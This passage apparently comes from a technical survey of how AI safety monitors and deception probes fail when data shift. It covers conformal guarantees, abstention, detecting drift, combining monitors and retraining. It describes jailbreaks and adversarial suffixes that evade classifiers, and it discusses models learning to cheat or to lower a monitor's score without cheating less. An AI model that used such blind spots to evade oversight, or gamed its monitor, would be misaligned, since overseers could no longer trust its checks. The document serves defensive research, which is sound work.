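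The average errors are also misleadingly low, because a rule that accepts nothing on a test set counts as having no error there. SHIFT-JEV met a 5% target in all 27 tests of each model, but it did so by accepting none of the shifted cases for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger one. When the researchers removed the correct option, so that every answer was wrong, the system abstained on only about 40% of cases.

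A confidence measure called the energy score was inverted for these models, with AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.20 for detecting mistakes. No bar passed the 10% test, so the system abstained on everything. Certification can therefore catch an inversion already present in the labelled data, but not one that develops afterwards. If the bell-curve monitor passes at −1 and 1 while healthy and then undergoes the noisy inversion, 96% of its accepted verdicts will be wrong.

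A target for overall error is also too weak for a safety monitor when harm is rare. If one case in a hundred is harmful, a monitor that labels every case benign meets a 1% error target without ever abstaining. The operator could instead certify a limit on the share of harmful cases that the system clears. To show with 90% confidence that this share is at most 5%, they would need to test the system on at least 45 harmful cases, even if it cleared none of them.

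### Where the abstentions go

When a monitor abstains, someone or something else has to decide. Suppose the bell-curve monitor handles 100,000 cases a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and abstains on scores between its clearing threshold of 0 and its alarm threshold of 1.326. Of the harmful cases, it raises an alarm on 372, clears 159 and sends 469 to reviewers. It also sends reviewers about 14,700 benign cases.

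If reviewers can examine only 5,000 cases a day and choose them at random, they will reach 154 of those 469. If the system lets the rest through, it misses 47% of all harmful cases, compared with 16% when reviewers examine everything. Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first would reduce this to 34%, as long as the ranking is sound. Blocking the unreviewed cases would stop the harmful ones, but also nearly 10,000 benign requests a day.

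An abstention rule can account for a fixed review capacity. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that minimise the cost of errors while keeping the abstention rate below a limit. But the limit may not hold when the data shift. If all the bell-curve monitor's scores rise by 1, the number of cases sent for review rises from about 15,200 to 40,600 a day. Under the quiet inversion, the number falls by 3%, even though the system would let almost all the harmful cases through.

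On the most severe shifts in the SHIFT-JEV experiments, the system abstained on almost everything. Abstaining prevents errors only if reviewers can judge all of those inputs instead, and in some services people aren't allowed to read the inputs. Faulkner and colleagues suggest sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger automated evaluator when privacy rules permit. They also tried a version of the system that reads only a noisy binary fingerprint of each input. With errors limited to 10% of accepted verdicts, this version could keep 14% of verdicts for one guard and less than 2% for the other two.

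Reviewers who see only abstentions never check the confident verdicts, where an inversion does the most damage. The operator can reserve part of the review capacity for a random sample of cleared cases. In the example above, reviewers who checked 500 of these cases a day would find about one harmful case if the monitor were healthy and about six under the quiet inversion.

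## Conformal guarantees when the data shift

Conformal prediction is a way of setting abstention thresholds with a guarantee about coverage that holds however inaccurate the monitor is. The monitor returns a set of labels instead of a single verdict, and coverage is the share of cases in which that set contains the true label. The operator chooses the target coverage in advance.

A safety monitor has four possible prediction sets. {harmful} and {benign} count as verdicts, while a set with both labels or neither counts as an abstention. The {benign} sets matter most for safety because the system lets those cases through.

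The coverage guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled cases used to set the thresholds. When the data shift, coverage can fall without warning, and most of the research in this section tries to prevent this or at least detect it.

### Building a prediction set

The usual method, split conformal prediction, needs labelled calibration cases that the developer did not use to train the monitor. Suppose the developer of the bell-curve monitor has 99 harmful ones and wants the set to contain "harmful" for 90% of harmful cases. The steps are:

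1. Give each calibration case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits it. For the label "harmful", the monitor's score with its sign reversed will do, since a harmful case with a low score is a strange one.
2. Sort the *n* nonconformity scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the 90th.
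3. For each new case, put "harmful" in the set if the case's nonconformity score is no higher than that value.

The 90th-lowest nonconformity score comes from the harmful case with the tenth-lowest monitor score, and that monitor score will be around −0.28. The prediction set therefore includes "harmful" when the monitor's score is at least −0.28.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short, clear proof. If a new harmful case comes from the same distribution as the 99 and all 100 are ranked by strangeness, the new case is equally likely to take any position, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 least strange. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or be calibrated probabilities, and harmful cases don't have to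 score above benign ones.

The position in step 2 is larger than *n* when there are fewer than nine harmful calibration cases for 90% coverage, or fewer than 99 for 99% coverage. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) sets the threshold to infinity when this happens, so every set contains the label.

Nine cases are enough for the guarantee but not for much confidence in any particular threshold, because the 90% is an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. With nine cases, there is a 13% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. To be 95% confident that the true coverage is at least 90%, the developer needs 29 cases, by the same calculation as for false alarms earlier.

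### Why rare harm needs its own threshold

The standard conformal method pools harmful and benign calibration cases and controls coverage over all of them. When harm is rare, a monitor can meet this coverage target by labeling every case benign, just as it can meet a target for overall error.

A good monitor can do almost as badly. Suppose the bell-curve monitor gives correct probabilities for traffic with 1% harm, and the developer measures nonconformity in the usual way, as one minus the probability the monitor gives the true label. With the pooled threshold for 90% coverage, the prediction set includes "harmful" only when the monitor's score is above 4.26, which happens in 0.06% of harmful cases. A quarter of harmful cases get the set {benign}, and nearly all the rest get an empty set.

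The class-conditional version avoids this by applying the three steps to each class separately. The set then includes "benign" when the score is at most 0.28 and "harmful" when it is at least −0.28. Cases that score below −0.28 therefore get {benign}, cases above 0.28 get {harmful}, and those in between get both labels. Of the harmful cases, 10% get {benign}, 14% get both labels and 76% get {harmful}. A label shift doesn't change these figures, because they don't depend on how common harm is.

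A monitor can reach its target coverage of harmful cases overall and still miss nearly all of those in one group. Guaranteeing the same coverage for every individual input would solve this, but Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for numerical predictions, any method that does so for all distributions must give intervals of infinite expected length. An operator can realistically ask for coverage within a few known groups, if each has enough labelled harmful cases.

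Some operators may care about a loss other than leaving out the true label. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes conformal risk control, which extends the guarantee to the average of any loss that falls as the prediction set grows. This method also requires exchangeability.

### Coverage after a shift

The table shows what happens if the operator keeps the thresholds of −0.28 and 0.28 while the bell-curve monitor's scores shift. The last column assumes that one case in a hundred is harmful.

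| Situation | Coverage, harmful | Coverage, benign | Coverage, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 61% | 99% | 98% |
| (b) All scores rise by 1 | 99% | 61% | 61% |
| (a) Uninformative | 24% | 90% | 89% |
| (c) Quiet inversion | 0.3% | 90% | 89% |
| (d) Noisy inversion | 24% | 24% | 24% |

When all the scores fall by 1, the ranking is unchanged and the AUROC stays at 0.921, but the system misses nearly four times as many harmful cases. Overall coverage rises because benign cases now meet their threshold more easily. The quiet inversion lowers overall coverage by less than one percentage point, even though the prediction sets for nearly all harmful cases now omit "harmful".

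Low coverage of harmful cases isn't enough to identify the failure either. It is 24% for both the uninformative monitor and the noisily inverted one. These two differ in the benign column, but a general fall in scores large enough to reduce harmful coverage to 24% would leave benign coverage high, much as it is for the uninformative monitor.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the operator knows how the mix of inputs has changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this for covariate shift. Each calibration case *i* gets the weight

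*w*(*x*ᵢ) / [*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ) + *w*(*x*)]

where *x* is the new input and *w* is the likelihood ratio, that is, how much more common an input is in the new data than in the old. The new case's own share, *w*(*x*) divided by the same total, goes to an imaginary calibration case of infinite strangeness. The threshold is then the lowest nonconformity score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

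Suppose the bell-curve monitor works on English but is uninformative on Japanese, so scores for harmful Japanese cases follow N(−1, 1). The developer has 100 harmful calibration cases, 90 in English and 10 in Japanese. On that mix, 90% coverage needs a threshold of about −0.72. If half of all harmful cases later arrive in Japanese, coverage falls to 67%. Weighting each Japanese calibration case by 5 and each English one by 5/9 lowers the threshold to about −1.85 and restores 90% coverage.

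If benign cases score the same in both languages, the repair raises the share of them with "harmful" in their sets from 39% to 80%. Coverage is then nearly 100% on English but only 80% on Japanese. Because ten cases carry half the weight, the threshold is only about as precise as one computed from 36 equally weighted cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wings make in a wind tunnel, with five input variables. A constructed covariate shift reduced coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true ratio and to 91.0% with estimated ratios. To estimate a ratio, they trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then divided its probability of "new" by its probability of "old". This method is attractive for a monitor because it needs new inputs but no new labels.

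This method has the same two requirements as the reweighted performance estimates described earlier. The probability of harm given the full input must be unchanged, so the method can't correct for a policy change that makes some previously acceptable requests count as harmful. The calibration data must also contain every kind of case that now arrives. For example, bomb requests in a new disguise are still harmful, so the shift may well be a pure covariate shift, but the operator needs labelled examples of the disguise to correct for it.

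The ratio must also be accurate, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out. Accuracy is feasible with five input variables but much harder to achieve with thousands.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that new traffic is a different mixture of known groups. They train a classifier to predict which group each new case belongs to, then weight the calibration cases from each group accordingly. The operator has to estimate only a few proportions instead of a ratio over all possible texts. The assumption fails for a new kind of attack, which belongs to none of the groups.

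### Weights that collapse

Leong tried weighted conformal prediction, with a target of 90% coverage, on the four safety classifiers from the shift-detection experiment: DeBERTa (86 million parameters), Text-Moderation (86 million), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Leong estimated the likelihood ratios with a logistic regression on each classifier's embeddings and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. The table gives coverage on the shifted prompts, first without weights and then with them.

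| Classifier | Jailbreaks | Paraphrased harm | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5%, 98.5% | 39.5%, 78.5% | 58.5%, 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79%, 81% | 36.5%, 37% | 90%, 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54%, 56% | 17.5%, 19% | 63%, 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69%, 76.5% | 19%, 19.5% | 47%, 53% |

The weights made a large difference only for DeBERTa, and even then not on the suffixes, which an attacker had optimised against DeBERTa. For the other three classifiers, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It assigned every calibration case a near-zero probability of belonging to the new data, so all the weights hit the lower limit of 0.1 and, being equal, had no effect.

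An operator could easily miss this, because the usual warning sign for weighting is a low effective sample size, and here it was at its maximum, 300 out of 300. Even the small gains in the table may come from the formula. Leong fixed the new case's weight at 1, ten times the weight of each calibration case. This raises the threshold from the 90.3rd percentile of the calibration scores to the 93rd, whether or not the weights are informative.

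The regression separated the prompts so easily because each embedding had at least 768 dimensions and there were only a few hundred prompts. Leong showed this with Text-Moderation by randomly splitting prompts from a single source into two halves. The regression still told the halves apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but did no better than chance on held-out prompts.

Compressing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they vary most prevented the collapse. On the jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong did not measure how compression affected coverage under the other kinds of shift.

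These recoveries are weaker evidence than they look. All the calibration prompts were benign and all the shifted ones harmful, so the data didn't meet the conditions for weighting. Reweighting benign cases can't reveal how harmful cases score. It can only loosen the threshold so that more prediction sets include "harmful", and Leong did not measure how many of those sets also included "benign". The higher coverage could simply mean that the system abstained on nearly everything.

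Weighting can also fail in the other direction, by making the threshold infinite so that the set contains every label. This happens when the new case's weight is far larger than all the calibration weights together. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, prevent this by replacing the new case's weight with the largest calibration weight. They also estimate the ratios from embeddings made for comparing the meanings of sentences, instead of from the raw text.

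They tested the method on six-option exam questions with 16 language models and 272 pairs of subjects, calibrating on one subject in each pair and testing on the other. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half the pairs fell short. The new method raised median coverage for every model, mostly by improving the pairs with the worst coverage, and the prediction sets grew modestly.

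Their guarantee allows coverage to fall below the target by an amount that depends on how far the nonconformity scores have shifted. This is useful for a mild shift, but in the quiet inversion the old and new distributions of harmful scores overlap by less than 5%, and the guaranteed minimum coverage is below zero. In either case, an operator can't calculate the shortfall without labels from the new data. Lin, Li and colleagues also warn against treating larger sets as a sign that the underlying model has become reliable.

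### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

An operator who keeps receiving labels can do without assumptions about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, loosen the threshold after each miss and tighten it after each success. They replace the fixed α with a working value that changes after every labelled case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a target of α = 0.1 and their choice of γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005.

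With this method, the share of misses provably approaches α for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. In predictions of the volatility of Fannie Mae's shares, the method kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed threshold failed. But as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, this guarantee is weaker than the ordinary conformal one because it covers only the average over the whole stream.

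The average can take a long time to settle when harm is rare. With the settings above, the gap between the actual and intended share of misses is provably at most 181/*T* after *T* labelled cases. To apply the method to harmful cases alone, the operator updates the threshold only when reviewers confirm that a case is harmful. Bringing the gap below 10 percentage points in the worst case then takes about 1,810 confirmed harmful cases, or about a year at five a day.

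If the score is inverted, the method reaches its target without producing useful verdicts. Suppose the bell-curve monitor undergoes the quiet inversion and the operator keeps the old calibration cases. After about 23 misses in a row, the working value drops below zero, and every set then includes "harmful" regardless of the score. The next nine or so harmful cases therefore count as successes and lift the working value back above zero. The system usually misses the next harmful case, and the cycle repeats. Coverage of harmful cases approaches 90%, but nearly all of it comes from the periods when every set includes "harmful".

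### When only abstentions get labels

Adaptive conformal inference needs the true label after every prediction it learns from. A safety system usually gets that label only when it sends a case to a reviewer. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. In each round, the system either returns a set of possible labels or requests the true label, and it gets no feedback on whether the sets it returns are correct.

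The method collects labels at random moments. For each labeled case, it computes how every candidate threshold would have done. It gives credit to thresholds whose set would have contained the true label, and more credit to stricter ones. It then chooses the thresholds with the most estimated credit more often. Because the labels are collected at random, the credit estimates are correct on average for the whole stream.

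Over *T* cases, the method asks for a label on a share *T*^(−1/3) of them, so a million cases need about 10,000 labels. The operator chooses a setting β, and expected coverage is at least

β − (2√ln *M* + 1) / *T*^(1/3)

where *M* is the number of candidate thresholds. With 32 thresholds and a million cases, coverage can fall short of β by at most about 5 percentage points.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on safety prompts. They trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts to assign one of 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. It was right on 78.5% of 8,584 ordinary test prompts but only 59.1% of 6,404 adversarially reworded prompts. With β at 0.75 and 64 candidate thresholds, coverage on the adversarial prompts was 72%, and the sets contained three labels on average. With eight thresholds, coverage was 78%, but the sets contained nearly six labels on average.

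They also compared their method, which used about 5% of the labels, with adaptive conformal inference, which used all of them. Adaptive conformal inference gave only slightly smaller sets at similar coverage, which is encouraging for operators who can get only a few labels.

The guarantee was loose at this scale. With 6,404 prompts and 32 thresholds, coverage could fall up to 25 percentage points below β, so a β of 0.9 guaranteed only 65% coverage, though actual coverage was well above that. The proof also requires the whole stream to be fixed in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who change their prompts after seeing how the system responds.

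The larger problem for a safety monitor is that the guarantee covers all labels combined, so it gives little protection against missed harm when harm is rare. The operator can't limit the random requests for review to harmful prompts, because nobody knows which prompts are harmful until a reviewer has checked them.

### Detecting a shift with conformal bets

Conformal methods can also test whether exchangeability still holds. The test gives each labelled case a conformal p-value, which is the share of calibration cases at least as strange as that case, with ties broken at random. These p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but cluster near 0 after a harmful shift.

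A gambler like the one who bet against the monitor's clearance rate can bet on this. The gambler starts with 1 unit and multiplies the total by 1.5 − *p* after each case, a factor that averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. As before, the chance of ever reaching 40 units without a shift is at most 1 in 40. The running total is called a conformal test martingale.

If there are plenty of harmful calibration cases and the gambler bets on each new harmful case, the gambler passes 40 units on about the tenth case under the quiet inversion, and on about the eighteenth if all the scores fall by 1 instead. Both changes make harmful cases score unusually low, so the operator can't tell from the alarm whether the ranking has inverted or only the threshold needs to move.

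*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two martingales to help identify the cause of a shift. The input martingale detects any change in the inputs. The label martingale tests whether the labels still fit the predictions, and once the inputs are found to have changed, it weights the calibration cases by estimated likelihood ratios. If only the input martingale rises, the shift is mild and the weights have corrected for it. If both rise, the new inputs are too unlike the calibration data for weighting to work. If only the label martingale rises, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

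On three tabular datasets in which that relation changed, their method raised the alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, with the same limit on false alarms, needed 537, 603 and 803. In a test where the mix of patients changed harmlessly, a standard conformal martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one didn't.

(Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding an assumption: a shift may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. The assumption always holds for the covariate shifts they test for. In other settings, an attacker who reacts to the latest result could violate it.)

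This diagnosis concerns the source of the change, but an operator choosing a repair needs to know whether the monitor still ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. Either a new disguise that inverts the ranking or a new language that only lowers every score could set off both martingales. The method also uses true labels to calculate its nonconformity scores, so rare harm slows it as much as it slows any other test.

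Leong ran a conformal martingale on classifier scores, without labels. With the same settings for all four classifiers, the martingale raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless streams, whereas the KS detector needed a separate threshold for each classifier. But Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores used as the reference. The martingale was also less sensitive for the larger classifiers. When shifted prompts made up 30% of the traffic, it detected the change in 57% of streams for Llama Guard, while the KS detector detected it in all of them.

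*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) describes an algorithm that lets the operator control either the probability of ever raising a false alarm or the average time until the first one. The restarted tests described earlier also control this average time.

### Changes in the model's settings

Coverage can fall even when the traffic stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested conformal prediction when the operator changes a language model's settings after calibration. They used eight small models, three levels of numerical precision and four temperatures. Temperature is the number by which software divides a model's raw outputs before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme.

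The largest failures occurred on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with the models running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Calibrating under those settings gave 90.2% coverage, almost exactly the target. Calibrating under one of the other 11 combinations of precision and temperature gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The effect was milder on two other datasets and small on the fourth, and for some models a mismatch raised coverage. The study found no simple rule for predicting how much a mismatch changes coverage, so an operator has to measure the change.

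These were question-answering models, but a guard model whose probabilities are used as scores has the same weakness. Suppose the bell-curve monitor outputs log-odds of 2*s* at a temperature of 1, and the developer sets a threshold on those log-odds that covers 99% of harmful cases. At a temperature of 0.5 the log-odds double, and the same threshold covers only 95%, so the system misses about five times as many harmful cases. The failure is purely miscalibration, because with only two labels a temperature change rescales the scores without reordering them, and the AUROC stays at 0.921.

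The simplest repair is to record the settings and recalibrate whenever they change. If the settings can change without the operator knowing, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every combination of settings and using the loosest of the resulting thresholds. This restored the target coverage for nearly all their models and datasets, but it made the prediction sets larger, and it protects only against the combinations the operator tested.

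### Coverage and ranking

If the operator labels plenty of new cases after each shift and recalibrates the thresholds for both classes, coverage returns to 90% for both harmful and benign cases, whether the monitor is degraded, miscalibrated or inverted. But the prediction sets are very different for the three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor, after recalibration | AUROC | Coverage | Sets with both labels | Accuracy of one-label sets |
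|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, or (b) miscalibrated | 0.921 | 90% | 14% | 88% |
| (a) Uninformative | 0.5 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| (c) or (d) Inverted | 0.079 | 90% | 90% | 0.5% |

The inverted monitor abstains on 90% of cases, and almost every verdict it gives is wrong. Its coverage is still exactly on target because each abstention is a set containing both labels, which always includes the true one. Even a procedure that ignored the input and included each label with 90% probability would have 90% coverage.

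Recalibration therefore fully repairs only the miscalibrated monitor. For the others, it replaces most of the dangerous {benign} sets with abstentions, which is worthwhile if reviewers can handle them. The operator can also use the labels collected for recalibration to calculate the AUROC, which, unlike coverage, distinguishes a useless score from an inverted one.

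## Choosing a response to each failure

Once an operator knows how a monitor has failed, the right response depends on what the system does with its scores.

### The same failure in different uses

Suppose the bell-curve monitor has four jobs:

- It blocks cases that score above 1.326.
- It clears cases that score below −1, a stricter threshold than the 0 used so far.
- It picks the 500 highest-scoring cases out of 100,000 for an audit, when 1,000 of the 100,000 are harmful.
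- It supplies a penalty in training, equal to the score.

The table includes one kind of miscalibration, a fall of 1 in every score, because a fall lets more harm through.

| Use | Healthy | All scores fall by 1 | (a) Uninformative | (c) Quiet inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases blocked | 37% | 9% | 1% | under 0.001% |
| Harmful cases cleared | 2% | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| Harmful cases found by the audit | 221 | 221 | 5 | 0 |
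| Extra penalty for a harmful episode | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The difference between an uninformative monitor and an inverted one matters a great deal for clearing but hardly at all for blocking, where both miss at least 99% of the harm. When the monitor is used for clearing, the operator wouldn't notice either failure from the workload, because healthy, uninformative and inverted monitors all clear half of the benign cases.

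A cascade also clears cases. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the rest goes through on the probe's score alone. If the bell-curve monitor escalated 5.5% of benign cases, it would escalate 66% of harmful cases when healthy, 5.5% when uninformative and about one in 6,000 under the quiet inversion. The second classifier can't catch the other harmful cases, however good it is, because it never receives them.

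In training, an inverted score rewards the behaviour it was meant to discourage. Suppose cheating on a task earns a model 1 extra unit of reward before the monitor's penalty. With a healthy monitor, cheating lowers the model's total reward by 1 unit on average. With an uninformative monitor, cheating raises it by 1 unit, as it would with no monitor, and with the quietly inverted monitor, by 3 units.

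Discarding suspicious episodes does less damage. If a tenth of episodes involve cheating and the developer discards the highest-scoring tenth, cheating episodes make up 4% of the remainder with the healthy monitor, 10% with the uninformative one and 11% with the inverted one. Penalizing high scores is risky even with a healthy monitor, because the model may learn to lower its score without cheating less. OpenAI treats it as a separate problem to monitor agents without encouraging evasion.

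### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor can limit the damage, but only if the system combines the two correctly. Suppose two monitors each behave like the bell-curve monitor, and their scores are independent among harmful cases and among benign ones. The operator could average the scores and set a threshold for 1% false positives. Alternatively, the operator could set a separate threshold for each monitor at 0.5% false positives and raise an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold, which also gives a combined false-positive rate of about 1%.

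| State of the second monitor | AUROC of the average | Recall, average | Recall, either alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.98 | 69% | 48% |
| Uninformative | 0.84 | 18% | 29% |
| Quietly inverted | 0.5 | 1% | 28% |

When both monitors work, averaging their scores is clearly better than raising an alarm whenever either monitor does. When one has failed, averaging is worse than using the healthy monitor alone, which has a recall of 37%. If the failed monitor is inverted, its low scores exactly cancel the healthy one's high scores, so the average contains no information even though each monitor's scores contain plenty. Under the either-alarm rule, the failed monitor can't suppress the healthy one's alarms, and recall stays near 28%.

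(The either-alarm rule doesn't protect against false alarms. If the second monitor has undergone the noisy inversion, the pair flags 29% of harmful cases and 29% of benign ones. At least that failure is conspicuous, and the operator can disconnect the offending monitor.)

For escalated exchanges, Anthropic's production system averages the two monitors' logits, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues had good reasons to average them. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, averaging a probe with a small classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. But both monitors had some skill on the attacks in those tests. If an attack inverted the probe while the classifier still worked normally, averaging with the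 same weights would give an AUROC of 0.42, assuming both monitors' scores follow bell curves.

The safe rule for clearing a case is to pass it only if both monitors score it low. *HydroJEV* (2026), which screens sensor data from water networks for attacks and faults, uses a similar rule. One version accepts a benign verdict only when a second judge returns the same verdict, and it always sends a case for review if the first screen's call fails. With two monitors whose scores follow bell curves and a clearing threshold of −1 for each, the pair clears 0.05% of harmful cases when both are healthy, 1.1% when one is uninformative and 2.2% when one is quietly inverted. However, the pair clears only 25% of benign cases instead of 50%.

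Neither rule helps if both monitors rely on the same shortcut and invert together.

### Resetting the threshold

A miscalibrated monitor needs new thresholds. The operator sets the alarm threshold so that only the permitted share of a recent sample of benign traffic scores above it. Because harm is rare, an unlabelled sample gives nearly the same threshold. If one case in a hundred is harmful and the operator sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of all recent scores, the bell-curve monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a recall of 32%, instead of the intended 1% and 37%.

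The benign prompts used to set the threshold must be current. A threshold set on old ones can miss most of the harmful prompts that a better threshold would catch, as happened on the jailbreak collection that Luo and colleagues used. On paraphrases and English prompts, though, a threshold set on old prompts nearly matched the recall of the best possible threshold.

Some apparent threshold failures come from a change in the share of harmful cases. When Luo and colleagues reweighted each dataset so that both classes counted equally, a threshold from the original data gave an F1 of 0.790 on the jailbreak collection, compared with 0.796 for the best threshold. An operator who chose a threshold by its false-positive rate doesn't need to change it just because harmful cases have become rarer.

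The operator needs labelled harmful cases to reset the *clearing* threshold, because it depends on how low harmful cases score. If every score has fallen by 1, the right clearing threshold is −2. But the operator can't tell from benign traffic whether harmful scores also fell by 1, or by 4.

Resetting the threshold without checking it against harmful cases can also hide an inversion. If an operator responds to the noisy inversion's many false alarms by raising the threshold by 2, the false-positive rate returns to 1% and the monitor appears to be fixed. But relative to the new threshold, the scores are exactly those of the quiet inversion. A few confirmed harmful cases would have shown that the ranking was backwards.

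Someone also has to decide which false alarms matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted error rate, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

### Retraining a degraded monitor

If the score has lost information, the operator needs a new score. Adding the new kind of data to the training set can provide one, but it may do little for other kinds. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, adding long prompts to a Gemini probe's training set cut the share of attacks it missed in long prompts from 88% to 1.3%. The share fell only from 36% to 29% for attacks that developed over several turns, and from 43% to 36% for attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. For known jailbreaks, it rose slightly, from 2.4% to 3.3%.

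In the tests described earlier, broader training worked well for new writing styles but not for new kinds of lie. A narrower probe may do better when the kind of misbehaviour changes. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on factual statements that followed an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2. Choosing the best kind of instruction for each dataset in hindsight raised the mean AUROC from 0.689, with the standard instructions, to 0.797, which is the gain of 0.108 mentioned earlier.

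The matched probe improved most over the standard probe on a dataset where the model faces pressure to lie about facts it knows. The standard probe was inverted there, with an AUROC of 0.374, and the matched probe reached 0.697. In one example, the model speaks for a company and answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

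Choosing the probes with hindsight inflates their score, but luck alone can't explain 0.697, because with about 200 examples the best of 23 uninformative probes would typically reach about 0.58. Natarajan and colleagues added synthetic experiments to the version of the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and conclude from them that similar gains are possible without hindsight if the developer knows the kind of deception in advance.

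An operator who doesn't know which probe suits the attack could run all 16 and raise an alarm when any of them fires. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each probe would need a much stricter threshold. If the probes' scores were independent and normally distributed, and only one probe suited the attack, recall would be about 12%, compared with 37% for that probe alone. But the scores of six of the real probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, so one could probably replace all six.

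In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Yoo and Skapars kept the original training data but restricted what the probe could use. They searched the 100 directions in which the activations varied most (the principal components) for a small subset that generalized from roleplaying to other deception datasets.

| Probe trained on roleplaying | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
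| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the middle row, a language model read the examples that activated each component most and least, and rated how likely the contrast was to generalise. This method needs no labels from the new data, so it is attractive just after a failure. With one model and one training set, it recovered 78% of the possible gain on one dataset and 25% on the other, so an operator should test it before relying on it. The bottom row is more useful as a benchmark than as a repair, because an operator with those labels could train a probe on them directly. Probes trained that way had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95 on the three datasets that Yoo and Skapars tested.

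The training method matters as well. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared probes fitted to separate the classes as sharply as possible with simpler probes based on each class's average activations. On the hardest benchmarks held out of training, the simpler probes separated safe and unsafe prompts more reliably. On familiar data they did worse, with a mean AUROC of 0.911 over nine models, against 0.954 for the sharply fitted probes. That drop seems acceptable for a backup monitor, but less acceptable if the probe is the only monitor.

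If a monitor ranks inputs by the wrong label, more data with that label won't help. Of the wrapped harmful requests that got past Luo and colleagues' filter for harmful intent, 35% produced a harmful response. Their classifier for attack success reduced that share to 6% while accepting the same share of requests.

### Whether to flip an inverted score

Flipping looks like the easiest repair, because it restores the bell-curve monitor's original AUROC without retraining. The operator only has to decide whether to flip, and a handful of labelled harmful cases can support that decision, whereas training a new probe may take hundreds. The operator could have a working monitor within hours of discovering an inversion.

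However, flipping recovers only the information the old score contains. It would raise the standard deception probe's score from 0.374 to 0.626, but the matched probe scored 0.697. Among wrapped harmful requests, it would raise the attention-based monitor's score for attack success from 0.220 to 0.780, but the retrained classifier reached 0.930.

The operator also has to choose the direction using labelled cases from the population where the score will be used. Reporting the larger of *A* and 1 − *A* makes even a useless score look worth flipping. For an uninformative monitor, the larger value averages 0.55 with 20 harmful test cases and 0.60 with five. Luo and colleagues calculate this value for their Japanese prompts, changing 0.228 to 0.772. But the translated prompts were 2.4 times as similar to one another as the English originals were, measured by shared character sequences, so a flip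 based on them might work only on text from the same translation software.

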